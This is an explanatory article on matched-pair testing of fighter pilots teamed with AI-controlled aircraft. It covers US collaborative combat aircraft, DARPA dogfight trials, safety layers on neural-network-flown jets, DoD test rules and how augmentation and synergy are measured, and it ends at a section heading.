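# Matched-pair testing of human pilots teamed with AI-controlled aircraft

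## Pilots, AI-controlled aircraft and the tests they go through

Matched-pair testing of human pilots teamed with AI-controlled aircraft measures what a pilot gains or loses by working with an aircraft flown by software. Testers run the same mission twice, hold the conditions as steady as they can and change only the arrangement they want to compare. In a simple pair, a fighter pilot first flies alone to intercept two hostile aircraft before they cross a defended line. The same pilot later flies an equivalent intercept while directing an AI-controlled aircraft that carries its own radar and missiles. The two intruders follow similar tracks, the weather is similar and the rules are the same. If the pilot stops one intruder alone and both with the second aircraft, the testers estimate that the arrangement added one interception, though an estimate from a single pair is very rough.

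The estimate includes the drawbacks of adding a second aircraft as well as the benefits. A pilot who is busy instructing another aircraft may check the radar less often or notice a threat later, and the score for the second flight reflects any resulting harm. However, the estimate doesn't isolate the effect of the software. The second flight also had more missiles and another radar in the air, so some of the gain would have come from any second aircraft. Measuring the software's contribution requires a different comparison, for instance with two crewed fighters.

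A matched pair is two test runs that are alike in everything that matters except the arrangement being compared. The baseline is the arrangement testers compare the team with. In the example above it is the pilot alone, and in the alternative it is two crewed fighters. A solo test scores the AI or its aircraft without a human teammate whose work counts towards the result. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a matched-pair flight test of a pilot with an AI wingman. The method comes from general experimental design, and the evidence so far comes from simulators, laboratories and demonstration flights.

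### Collaborative combat aircraft

Such tests are urgent in the United States because the US Air Force plans to fly collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets, with crewed fighters under a pilot's direction. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Air Force Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA)* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, lists air combat, ground attack, electronic warfare, targeting and reconnaissance as possible missions. Air Force officials have put the price at roughly a third of a crewed fighter's. They based their early planning figure of 1,000 aircraft on pairing two with each of about 500 advanced fighters, so a test in which a pilot directs only one uncrewed jet is simpler than the arrangement they assumed.

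Production has begun. In June 2026, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, General Atomics won a contract for its FQ-42 and Anduril won one for its FQ-44. The Air Force wants more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. It buys the "mission autonomy" software separately, from a pool of six companies. Three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are competing to become the main supplier, and the Air Force is due to choose one by summer 2027. A common, government-owned software architecture should let any of these companies' programs run on different airframes.

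For a tester, the split makes the airframe and the AI pilot separate things. An AI pilot is software that flies an aircraft and chooses its manoeuvres without continuous human control. An FQ-44 with one company's AI pilot may be a quite different partner from the same FQ-44 with another's, so a good result with one program is little evidence of how the next will perform. The split also lets testers make an unusually clean comparison between two rival programs, using the same human and the same airframe. The results can affect a supplier's income, since the Air Force will pay the full licence fee only if the software meets the needs of the people who fight with it.

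### Who flies which aircraft

In some tests, the AI flies the aircraft in which the person sits. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) describes an F-16 that flew with Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, aboard while the AI pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. Such a flight tests teaming only when the person has a share of the mission, such as managing the radar and weapons while the AI handles the flying. Test aircraft often carry a safety pilot who can take over from the AI, but testers don't score the safety pilot's work, so these flights are still solo tests. A matched pair is easier to interpret here than in tests with a wingman, because both runs use one aircraft with one set of sensors and missiles.

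With a separate wingman, the pilot flies one aircraft and the AI flies another. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) reports an October 2026 flight in which an F-22 pilot sent high-level directives to one YFQ-44A, the prototype of the FQ-44, and the YFQ-44A's software worked out the manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. The pilot in this arrangement has to fly a fighter and direct a second aircraft at the same time, and the test has to measure how well the pilot does both.

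One pilot may also direct several aircraft. Each additional aircraft brings weapons and sensors but takes more of the pilot's attention, unless the aircraft can divide some of the work among themselves. Collaborative combat aircraft have begun to do this. In November 2026, Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that Shield AI's Hivemind software had flown several of them in formation and carried out tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. Three aircraft might take little more attention than one if the pilot can give one order to the whole group, but if each needs its own orders, the third may distract the pilot more than its weapons and sensors help.

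The person directing the AI-controlled aircraft does not have to fly a plane at the same time. In a 2024 trial by Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa, a "battle manager" in the rear seat of an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to two AI-flown L-29s while someone else flew the L-39, as Aerospace Testing International reported in December 2025. Results from this arrangement are a poor guide to single-seat fighters, where one person must fly, watch for threats and direct the other aircraft.

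### In, on and out of the loop

Within any of these arrangements the human may have more or less say over what the software does. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) uses three levels:

- Human in the loop: the software recommends an action and a person must approve or reject it. The uncrewed jet proposes a target and waits for the pilot's consent.
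- Human on the loop: the software acts while a person monitors it and steps in when something goes wrong. The jet attacks, and the pilot can call it off.
- Human out of the loop: the software acts without human oversight. The jet carries on with its task after jamming has cut the radio link.

One aircraft can pass through all three levels in a single mission. The Department of Defense therefore advises testers to evaluate a system with and without human involvement, to include cases where the expected intervention never comes, and to test the switches between levels. In matched-pair testing, the level is part of the team's arrangement, so a pilot who must approve every shot and a pilot who only watches belong to different teams, even if the aircraft, software and mission are identical. If testers combine their flights, the average will not accurately describe either team.

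Labels such as "on the loop" can also mislead. In missile defence, the guidebook's example, operators may have too little time to apply any judgement, and may trust the system blindly or refuse to trust it at all. Close-range air combat has the same difficulty. A pilot who has two seconds to veto an action counts as on the loop under the test plan, but is probably out of the loop in practice.

US policy defines autonomous weapons more narrowly, by whether the system chooses its own targets. Under Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense summarises in the same guidebook, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It is semi-autonomous if it attacks only what an operator has selected. An aircraft can therefore fly itself and still count as semi-autonomous, which is how the Air Force describes its new jets.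 The AI-flown L-29s also fit this description, because a human named the target while the software flew the aircraft and fired virtual missiles.

### Tool or teammate

Fighter pilots have worked with automatic equipment for decades, and testers know how to measure a person using a machine. Whether an AI wingman calls for anything new depends on whether it is more than a machine in use. Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*, drew the line for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit organisation that does research for the US government. A tool, in their account, handles inputs and has no goals, needs direct instruction before it acts and completes only the functions assigned to it. A machine is a teammate when it and the human meet three conditions together:

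- they pursue the same goal;
- they both affect the current state of the problem;
- they coordinate their actions.

Their example is search and rescue. A person and a machine searching separate sections of a conflict zone are not a team, even though both work toward the same outcome. They become a team when they search the same area and adjust to each other as they go. In a fuller example, a drone finds survivors in a collapsed building and alerts a ground robot, which pulls them out and takes them to a human medic. Where the drone looks determines what the robot does next, and so which patient the medic sees.

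An autopilot that holds altitude is a tool rather than a teammate. An uncrewed jet that patrols its own sector and exchanges nothing with the pilot is not a teammate either, however capable it is, because it doesn't coordinate with the pilot. Flying side by side is also not enough. When the YFQ-42 and YFQ-44 first flew alongside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, the fighters did not control them, as D'Urso noted. Those flights were therefore evidence more about sharing airspace safely than about teaming.

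The AI-flown L-29s are harder to classify. The battle manager gave them single commands such as "engage adversary number two", and Lockheed Martin's programme manager, Gabe Beard, told Aerospace Testing International that the company was still "crawling" in how the human sends commands. Such direct instruction is typical of a tool, but the command set only the goal and left the software to read uncertain sensor data, manoeuvre against an opponent whose strategy it did not know and decide when to fire. On the three conditions, this looks like a team with limited, mostly one-way coordination. Many early pairings of pilot and AI will probably fall in this middle ground.

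Whether an AI-controlled aircraft is a tool or a teammate determines what testers have to observe. With a tool, Wojton and colleagues argue, measuring the human who uses it describes performance well enough. With a teammate, testers must measure the human, the machine and the team, since knowledge of the members does not predict how they will perform together. A teammate can also set tasks for itself and, by implication, for the human. When a wingman reports a new threat, the pilot has to respond, and that extra work appears only when the two fly together. Such a pairing is usually called a human-machine team or human-autonomy team.

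### Developmental and operational testing

Developmental testing checks whether a new military aircraft's design works, including whether the data link holds, the software follows a command to turn back, and a missile separates cleanly. Operational testing checks whether typical users can carry out realistic missions with the aircraft. Matched pairs can be used in either kind of test, but the pilots will be different. An experienced test pilot who has spent months with the engineers knows the software's quirks and may get more from it than a squadron pilot will, so a gain in a developmental test is only a first indication of what ordinary units can expect.

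The US programme has run developmental and operational tests at the same time. According to the Congressional Research Service, in late 2025 the two prototypes were in developmental testing in California while an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada carried out operational assessments. A Senate committee had asked for a report on whether the unit duplicated other testing. In February 2026, Air Combat Command announced a new phase of developmental testing, for weapons integration, and in April it announced that the experimental unit had finished an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base. In July, the U.S. Air Force sent F-15EX fighters to Japan to test teaming with an uncrewed MQ-28 Ghost Bat. Trevithick (2026), in *USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*, reported plans to use the exercise Emerald Flag to test how the programme's drones work with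 crewed aircraft.

Traditionally, developmental tests came first and operational tests followed as a separate stage. The Department of Defense now wants the stages to overlap and to continue after an aircraft enters service, partly because developers keep changing the software and partly because some serious failures are too rare to show up beforehand. The drawback is that comparison results go out of date quickly, because a squadron may receive a new version of the AI pilot before analysts have finished with the old one.

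### From simulation to flight

Pilots normally work with an AI-controlled aircraft in some form of simulation before they fly with it. The military classifies tests as live, virtual or constructive. Live tests use real people and real aircraft, virtual tests put real people in simulated aircraft, and constructive tests simulate both. The Department of Defense advises programmes to start with mostly constructive tests and add virtual and live elements as the system matures.

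The autonomy software goes through its own series of tests. Engineers connect the code to a simulated aircraft (software in the loop), then run it on the actual flight hardware with simulated inputs (hardware in the loop). Anduril said it had tested control of the YFQ-44A from a crewed fighter in both ways before anyone tried it in flight. The software may then be tested on surrogates, which are aircraft that stand in for the final one. The guidebook's suggested sequence runs from a simulated physics model to a small drone such as the RQ-23A TigerShark, then to a fighter-sized testbed such as the X-62A, and last to the operational aircraft. Surrogates can also prepare the humans. The January 2025 version of the Congressional Research Service's brief described a project with three converted F-16s that was partly intended to teach pilots how autonomous software behaves. Any surrogate is limited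 by how closely it matches the final aircraft, so a pilot's partnership with a converted F-16 may not carry over to a jet that turns, accelerates and senses its surroundings differently.

In their 2024 trials, Lockheed Martin and the University of Iowa flew real jets with simulated enemies and missiles. They began with one AI-flown L-29 against a virtual opponent, moved on to two L-29s that communicated with each other, and then added the L-39 with the battle manager aboard. Combining real and simulated elements suits paired comparisons because testers can start a simulated enemy from the same position, with the same weapons, as often as they like.

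Constructive runs can be repeated thousands of times, which makes them good for finding faults in the AI pilot. But a simulated human does not tire, lose track of a radio call or come to distrust a wingman after one bad turn unless someone has programmed it to. Matched pairs can therefore measure a real pilot's work with an AI only in virtual tests, where a person flies a simulator, or in live flights. Simulators allow many more pairs in a short time, but live flights add acceleration, real radio delays and physical danger, any of which could change how much attention a pilot has left for a second aircraft.

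## What testing the AI alone shows and what it leaves out

Most published results for AI pilots come from tests of the AI alone, first in simulators and then in real jets, where separate software limits what the AI can do with the aircraft. These tests can show that an AI pilot flies safely and fights well, but they show much less about how a human will perform with the AI as a partner.

### From simulated dogfights to real jets

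Many air-combat AI pilots learn by reinforcement learning. The software tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward or penalty, and gradually shifts towards the actions that earn more. In 2019 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, started a competition to find out whether AI could learn to dogfight. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the simulator and practice opponents that the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built for the eight competing teams. The easiest opponent, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed. The hardest had learned by self-play, in which the newest version of a program fights stored copies of earlier versions and joins them once it wins often enough.

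In the final, in August 2020, Heron Systems' AI beat Lockheed Martin's by 16 kills to 4. It then fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course, who wore a virtual-reality headset. The AI won all five fights, which began from neutral positions at different altitudes. It won most of them quickly, with very accurate gunfire as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived those early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring aggressively, but still lost.

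The simulator gave the AI perfect information about the state of both aircraft, an advantage that no real aircraft offers. The organisers designed the pilot's display to show the same information, but Banger still had to read it while flying. Five fights against one pilot is also a very small sample. An AI with only a 55% chance of beating this pilot in each fight would still win all five about one time in twenty. The result is therefore decent evidence that the AI was the better dogfighter in that simulator, but poor evidence of how much better.

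DARPA's next programme, Air Combat Evolution, put AI pilots into the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the software had trained on "billions" of simulated engagements and consistently beat human pilots in the simulator. Those simulations had no rules against overloading the airframe, so the developers had to add some before the live dogfights. Some of the AI's advantage in the simulator may have come from turns that would have damaged a real jet.

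The team flew 21 missions without dogfights, starting in late 2022. Two pilots aboard switched between AI agents. Ryan Hefron, the programme's manager, said they never had to take control from the AI. In September 2023 the X-62A began fighting F-16s with human pilots. The AI flew defensively at first and attacked later, often coming within 2,000 feet of its opponent. Some fights started head-on and others with one aircraft at a disadvantage.

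Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* reported that officials withheld the win–loss record on national security grounds. They said only that the AI agents had "performed well in general". Hefron argued that asking who won misses much of what the team had tested. That is reasonable, because the programme mainly aimed to find out whether machine-learning software could be trusted to fly a fighter. DARPA said the X-62A never broke the norms that human pilots follow for safe flight, but outsiders have no combat score.

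Testing has since spread to ordinary fighters. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent was flying an F-16 from the VENOM programme, which converts standard F-16s into test aircraft. The conversion kit gives the AI access to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software, and the pilot aboard can use a switch to hand control to the AI or take it back. DARPA published no scores. It plans to test several AI agents on the converted jets, and says this testing will later make it possible for pilots to command teams of uncrewed aircraft.

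In the X-62A's most recent tests, in April 2026, an AI agent flew the aircraft through 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet in eight flights, according to *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts* (Ryan, 2026). The agent used live data from an infrared sensor on the aircraft, whereas earlier autonomy tests had relied more on simulated information about the target. Using live data removes part of the artificial advantage that Heron's AI had in 2020. But Ryan doesn't give the number of attempts, so the success rate is unknown, and there is no figure for a human pilot flying the same intercepts with the same sensor.

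### Software that overrides the AI

Testers cannot fully explain what a neural network will do in a new situation, so they surround it with simpler software that they can check. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, describe the arrangement for the XQ-58A, an uncrewed jet that first flew under the control of machine-learning agents in July 2023. The network received data on the aircraft's own state, the safety limits and other objects nearby. It issued three commands: how fast to roll, how much throttle to use and how hard to pull up or push down. With nobody aboard, a remote pilot did the job of a safety pilot. Protection came in three layers:

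- On the aircraft, command limiters cut any command down to a fixed minimum or maximum, and an automatic cut-off disabled the AI if the jet exceeded its speed or altitude limits.
- In the AI software, developers had trained the agents to stay inside the limits, and an agent would disable itself if it went outside them.
- In the test procedures, the remote pilot could disable the AI at any time and had to do so if the aircraft exceeded an abort limit. The team also held a briefing on the unsafe behaviour it might see.

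These protections affect the score as well as the safety of the flight. Suppose the AI orders a 7 g turn and the limiter allows only 5 g. The outcome then depends on both the AI and the limiter, so changing the limit could change the result even if the AI stays the same. The limits could also affect the team's result in a matched pair, because a pilot who expects a hard turn from a wingman and sees a gentle one may misjudge where the wingman will be a few seconds later. Testers therefore need to record the limits in force and how often those limits took effect.

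The Air Force is still developing such rules. Alongside the April 2026 intercepts, it ran a second X-62A programme to evaluate rules meant to keep an autonomous aircraft within limits set by its operators, Ryan reported. The programme used an AI agent from an outside supplier, which is a useful precedent for a fleet that may carry several companies' software.

### An opponent is not a teammate

Humans took part in both the AlphaDogfight final and the X-62A dogfights as the AI's opponents. In a dogfight, every kill for the AI is a loss for the human, so the score can't measure cooperation.

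Some habits that help an AI fight a human may make it a bad wingman. For example, being hard to predict helps it against an opponent, but a pilot flying beside it needs to know roughly what it will do next. Heron's AI also fought one-on-one, so the contest didn't require it to stay out of a friend's line of fire, choose a different target from its leader's or report what it had seen. Its 5–0 win doesn't show whether it can do these things.

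An AI's skill in attacking a human pilot is weak evidence of its skill in supporting one. DeMay and colleagues suggest that results like theirs can build people's confidence in their future automated counterparts. They may, but that confidence is useful only if the AI is good at the job it is given. DARPA also treated teaming as a separate step. After the 2023 dogfights, Hefron said that collaborative dogfighting by a human and an AI pilot was a milestone still to come, according to Breaking Defense.

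### What two solo scores imply about a team

Even good solo scores for both members leave the team's score wide open. Suppose a pilot alone succeeds in 60% of missions and an AI alone in 70%. Suppose also that their successes are independent, so that knowing whether the pilot would succeed in a given mission gives no clue to whether the AI would. On average, 100 missions would divide up like this:

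| | AI alone would succeed | AI alone would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone would succeed | 42 | 18 |
| Pilot alone would fail | 28 | 12 |

The simplest possible team would follow either the pilot or the AI in each mission. The choice would make no difference in the 42 missions where both would succeed or the 12 where both would fail, but it would matter in the other 46. The team would succeed in 42 + 18 + 28 = 88% of missions if it always chose correctly in those 46, and in only 42% if it always chose wrongly.

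If *q* is the share of those 46 missions in which the team follows the right member, its success rate is 0.42 + 0.46*q*. Choosing by coin toss gives 65%, which is better than the pilot alone (a positive augmentation effect) but worse than the AI alone (a negative synergy effect). To match the AI's 70%, the team must choose correctly in about 61% of the missions where the choice matters. If the pilot decides when to overrule the AI and is right less often than that, the team does worse than the AI alone.

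The 42% and 88% also depend on treating the pilot's and the AI's successes as independent. They are probably not exactly independent, since bad weather or a skilled enemy makes a mission harder for both. If the AI would succeed in every mission where the pilot would, the range shrinks to 60–70%. If they never fail in the same mission, it widens to 30–100%. The solo scores are the same in all these cases. Testers could measure how often the successes overlap by giving the pilot and the AI the same missions separately, but they can measure *q* only by letting the two work together.

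Real teams can also fall outside the range, because each member changes what the other does. A pilot who is busy sending instructions may miss a threat they would have noticed flying alone, and so lose a mission that either member could have won alone. A team may also win a mission that both members would have lost alone, for example if the AI draws an enemy's attention while the pilot attacks from another direction.

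### The case for testing the team and its members

Wojton and colleagues conclude that the team must be the unit of analysis. They divide what testers should measure into capability (what the team can do when it arrives at the test), interaction (how its members work together during the mission), and performance (the results). Solo tests can cover much of each member's capability and individual performance, but not interaction, which needs at least two active members. Interaction includes whether the human and the machine understand their roles, and whether one can take over work when the other has too much. In the 60% and 70% example, *q* measures interaction.

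In their account, the interaction between pilot and AI is hard to foresee partly because the AI can create extra work for the pilot. Each may also have a picture of the situation that the other can't inspect, and the AI may control what information passes between them.

The briefing's claim that nobody can predict a team's performance from its members is probably too strong if taken literally. An AI that keeps losing control of its aircraft in solo flight is unlikely to help anyone, and in the example above, the solo scores rule out some results for a team that only chooses between its members. The briefing also presents a framework based on earlier research, and it doesn't compare predicted team scores with actual ones. The weaker claim, that solo scores leave too much uncertainty to decide whether a team works, is much easier to defend and enough to justify team tests.

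Solo tests still have to come first for safety, since nobody should fly close to an AI that hasn't shown it can respect basic limits. Dogfighting is dangerous even between humans. James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, pointed to dozens of mid-air collisions among F-16 and F/A-18 crews over recent decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

Solo tests are also the only practical way to look for rare failures. Suppose an AI pilot makes a dangerous dive once in 10,000 engagements. Fifty flights with a human partner would have about a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the fault, while 100,000 simulated engagements should reveal it about ten times. Testers can use programs to vary the weather, sensor errors and starting positions automatically, and to search for conditions where a small change produces a large change in the AI's behaviour. If the simulator is accurate,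 testers can use the results to choose which situations to prioritise in the much smaller number of team flights.

Finding the cause of a team's failure often requires solo results too. If a team misses an intercept and the AI also fails alone under the same conditions, engineers should probably look at the software first. If the pilot and the AI each succeed alone, the problem is more likely to lie in how they worked together. Wojton and colleagues point out that a machine can also perform poorly in a mission that the team completes. The pilot may have noticed the mistake and covered for it, and might be too busy to do so next time. For the same reason, they warn against judging a team by mission outcomes alone. This applies to matched-pair tests too, because a pair that records only whether each run succeeded can show a difference but not what caused it.

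### Hazards in the handoff

The XQ-58A flights illustrate how a test of the AI alone can still depend on the people around it. Ryan Bowers, of the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and John Thomas, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, examined the test after the mandatory airworthiness and safety reviews but before the aircraft flew. They used system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. Analysts map who controls what and what information each controller receives. For each command, they then ask four questions:

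- What if nobody gives the command when the situation requires it?
- What if someone gives it when it is dangerous?
- What if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order?
- What if it stops too soon or lasts too long?

Bowers and Thomas explain the method with the example of an uncrewed jet coming in to land with little fuel. Its software detects sideways movement at altitude, infers that the crosswind is too strong and abandons the landing. The remote operator has a report that the crosswind at the landing site is acceptable, so they expect the jet to land and don't order a forced landing in time. The software and the operator both respond reasonably to the information they have. A test of either one alone could easily miss the danger, because it arises from the fact that they have different information.

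For the XQ-58A itself, the analysts treated the AI as a black box that might do anything at any moment, and asked whether the safety layers could cope. According to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook, the study, first presented in 2023, found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some of the issues involved only the machine. The command limiters checked each command separately, so they would not have stopped a dangerous combination of roll and pull in which each was within its own limit. They also did not compare commands with earlier ones, so they could have let through commands that swung back and forth more and more violently. Testers could not easily change the speed and altitude at which the automatic cut-off worked, so they couldn't try it out without pushing the aircraft to its real limits.

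Other findings concerned the handoff between human and AI. The remote pilot could see whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the AI was not always in control when it was. MIT AeroAstro's *“Safety implications of autonomous vehicles” wins Best Paper at 2023 Symposium*, which reproduces the study's abstract, describes the possible results of such confusion as catastrophic. A pilot who believes the AI is flying may wait for it to correct a dive when it has no control of the aircraft. When the AI handed back control, the aircraft was supposed to level its wings and nose and hold its speed before the remote pilot took charge. The analysts found that this safeguard created new risks.

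The study is good evidence that the standard reviews had missed hazards in this programme, including some in the interaction between the human and the software. It does not show how often a pilot would be confused, because STPA identifies ways an accident could happen but not their probabilities. The quality of its results also depends heavily on the experts who take part. To measure how often confusion occurs, testers would have to put pilots through many handoffs and record how quickly and accurately they recognise whether a human or the software is flying. The switch in the VENOM F-16s may make this clearer than the XQ-58A's displays did, but testers would still have to check that pilots can tell when they are busy or under attack.

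### What US rules require

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect in December 2024, sets out the main US rules for this kind of operational testing. A programme's test strategy must include a plan for evaluating human-machine teaming. Testers must also examine how the AI model interacts with the rest of the system and with the human-machine team, so testing the model alone would not be enough.

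Paragraph 3.3 of the manual requires testers to consider how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the conditions in which it normally performs as expected. Testers must check whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. They must also evaluate usability, response times, users' confidence in the system, the instructions they receive, and the operational effectiveness and suitability of the human-machine team. The paragraph also requires this evaluation to continue after the system enters service, in case updates to the model change the results.

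Paragraph 3.3 doesn't require a comparison with the pilot alone or with any other baseline, so testers could satisfy it by showing that a team works well enough, without finding out whether the AI improved the pilot's performance. It also describes workload as the amount of work the system can handle, whereas researchers who study teaming usually mean the mental effort a task demands of the person. Elsewhere in the manual, the department calls for cognitive and physiological measurements of human operators, but a test plan that followed only this definition could miss an overloaded pilot.

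The larger gap is that the manual does not apply to reinforcement learning, the method behind many air-combat AI pilots. The Department of Defense wrote it mainly for supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, and said it would extend the rules when test procedures for other methods had matured. As of December 2026, it does not appear to have published a revised version. Paragraph 3.3 shows part of the difficulty, because it suggests judging whether a test is adequate by comparing the test data with the training data. That works for a program that learned to recognise aircraft from a fixed collection of images, but an AI pilot that learned from billions of simulated fights generated its own experience, so there may be no comparable collection to examine.

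The manual would seem to cover only part of the AI in some aircraft, such as an uncrewed jet that might use supervised learning to identify a target and reinforcement learning to manoeuvre towards it. Such a jet would still need operational testing under the department's general instructions, but the exclusion removes the specific requirement to plan for and evaluate the human-machine team. Certification is also unsettled. When officials described the X-62A dogfights in 2024, Valpiani said there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning, as Breaking Defense reported.

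Developmental testers can use the 2025 guidebook, which covers autonomous systems that use machine learning and has no such exclusion. But the guidebook is only advisory, and in it the Department of Defense acknowledges that its models and measures for human-autonomy teaming are not yet comprehensive or mature. A test director can still choose to apply paragraph 3.3 to an AI pilot trained by reinforcement learning. Most of that paragraph's questions about the human pilot, such as whether he or she can predict the aircraft's next move, are just as relevant however the software learned to fly.

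## Choosing what to compare and what to measure

A pilot teamed with an AI-controlled aircraft can do better than one baseline and worse than another, so each question about teaming needs its own baseline. An air force whose pilots will fly anyway wants to know what an uncrewed jet adds to each pilot. A buyer who could pay for more crewed fighters instead wants to know which purchase wins more missions. An engineer may only want to know whether a new display works better than the old one.

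### Five baselines

| Baseline | What the comparison shows | Decision it can inform |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot alone | What the pilot gains from everything the arrangement adds | Whether to send uncrewed jets with the pilot |
| AI alone | What the human adds to the software | How much to leave to the AI |
| The same number of aircraft, all crewed | How an AI-controlled wingman compares with a human one | Whether uncrewed jets can take crewed fighters' places in a formation |
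| The same team with a different interface or division of work | Which way of working together is better | Which display, commands or approval rule to adopt |
| A force of equal cost | Which force does more for the same money | What to buy |

The pilot alone is the simplest baseline to fly. Suppose one pilot with two uncrewed jets succeeds in 70% of intercept missions, and the same pilot alone succeeds in 40%. The 30-point gain is the right number for a commander deciding whether to send jets that are already available, but it shouldn't be read as the effect of teaming, because some of it comes from the extra radars and missiles, as in the opening example.

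A third kind of run can separate the effect of the extra aircraft from the effect of coordination. Testers keep all three aircraft, but each uncrewed jet patrols a fixed sector and exchanges nothing with the pilot. If this group succeeds in 62% of missions, the extra aircraft account for 22 of the 30 points and coordination for the other 8. The split is fair only if the fixed patrol is a sensible plan, because a poor one would make coordination look more valuable than it is.

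Now suppose three crewed fighters succeed in 75% of the same missions. The team's 70% success rate is 30 points higher than one baseline, 8 points higher than another and 5 points lower than that of the three crewed fighters, but the team puts one pilot at risk instead of three.

A comparison with crewed fighters can still mix the AI's skill with differences between the airframes. If the uncrewed jet carries fewer missiles than a fighter, testers who want to judge the AI should give the crewed wingman the same smaller load, but those deciding which formation to send should let each aircraft carry its normal load. A simulator can separate skill from airframe more cleanly, because a human and an AI can take turns flying the same simulated wingman.

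Testers who replace the solo flights with an existing pilot proficiency standard lose the main advantage of a matched pair, which is that the same person flies both runs, because a published standard describes pilots in general. The Department of Defense recommends such standards as benchmarks for autonomous systems, but warns that they may not exist or may not suit the new task, and that some depend on an expert's judgement.

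The cleanest pair changes only how the human and the AI work together and keeps the pilot, aircraft and weapons the same. This change alone can make a large difference. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a ground vehicle crossing a mined area while a drone scanned the roads ahead. The simulated AI judged the footage faster than the simulated human, but its performance varied more across terrains. They kept the abilities of both fixed and changed who did what. In one version the human had to approve the AI's judgements, in another the AI could overrule the human when it was clearly more confident, and in another the two divided the roads by terrain.

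These changes alone significantly altered the results, measured as travel time and mines hit. The combined systems' results didn't fall neatly between those of humans alone and AI alone. A larger map with the same density of mines also changed how some arrangements ranked. The study simulated its humans in software, with rules such as growing more suspicious after a run of roads marked clear, so the size of the effect in real people remains unknown. Still, the result is a good reason to try at least two ways of dividing the work before concluding that teaming doesn't help.

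To compare forces of equal cost, testers need the price ratio between uncrewed and crewed aircraft. If an uncrewed jet costs a third as much as a crewed fighter, as Air Force officials have suggested, three fighters with six uncrewed jets cost as much as five fighters. *Employing Manned and Autonomous Machines* (Cooley and Oswalt, 2024) uses $30 million for the most expensive military drones and about $80 million for an F-35. A drone then costs about three-eighths as much as a fighter, so four fighters with eight drones would cost about as much as seven fighters.

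Both ratios use purchase prices only, so they leave out training, maintenance and the cost of replacing aircraft lost in combat. Flying forces of this size repeatedly would be extremely expensive, so most equal-cost comparisons will probably come from simulations that use success rates from smaller tests. Any error in those rates will carry through to the simulation's results.

### Augmentation and synergy

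Two subtractions summarise how a team compares with its members. Let *H* be the success rate of the human alone, *A* that of the AI alone and *T* that of the team:

- augmentation effect = *T* − *H*
- synergy effect = *T* − max(*H*, *A*), where max(*H*, *A*) is the larger of the two solo rates

In the earlier example, the pilot alone succeeds in 60% of missions and the AI alone in 70%. If together they succeed in 66%, the augmentation effect is 66 − 60 = +6 percentage points and the synergy effect is 66 − 70 = −4 points. The team does better than the pilot alone but worse than the AI alone.

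The +6 matters when a human will do the job anyway and the only choice is whether to provide the AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) make this point in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* about tasks that nobody can fully automate for legal, ethical or safety reasons. The −4 matters when the air force is free to decide who does the task, because it could leave the task to the AI and give the pilot something else to do, or change the way the pilot steps in.

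A pilot can have something to offer even when the synergy effect is negative. If the two members' successes are independent, as in the earlier example, a team that always followed the right member would reach 88%. This team reaches 66%, which implies that it follows the right member in only about 52% of the missions where the choice matters, barely better than chance. The −4 is therefore evidence against this way of combining the pilot and the AI, and a better interface might reverse it.

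The result also depends on how testers measure success. If the score counts only hostile aircraft shot down, a pilot who correctly stops the AI from attacking a civilian aircraft adds nothing to the score and may slow the team down. Testers should score attacks on civilian aircraft as errors before they conclude that the AI would do better without the pilot.

Most researchers don't collect the data needed to calculate synergy. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026, *AutoAnalysis*) used an automated review of experiments with generative AI to find 1,955 comparisons between people working with AI and people working alone. Only 171 of these, about 9%, also had a result for the AI alone. On average, the human-AI teams did better than the humans alone but worse than the better of the two members alone, so a test without an AI-alone run could easily miss a loss like the one in the example.

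Small tests create another problem, because the better solo score is partly luck. Suppose the pilot, the AI and the team all have a true success rate of 60%, and each attempts ten missions. The higher of the two solo scores will average about 69%, so the team will appear to be about 9 points worse than its better member, even though all three are equally good. Testers can avoid this by reporting the team's difference from each member separately, or by using earlier data to decide which member is stronger.

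The two formulas work best when the pilot and the AI share one jet, as in the X-62A. If the AI flies a separate wingman, the augmentation effect includes the value of the second aircraft. To measure the synergy effect fairly, testers would need AI pilots to fly both aircraft in the AI-alone run. They would also need a run without AI in which a second human flies the other aircraft. A test report should therefore state how many aircraft took part in each run and who flew them.

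### When the AI may not fly alone

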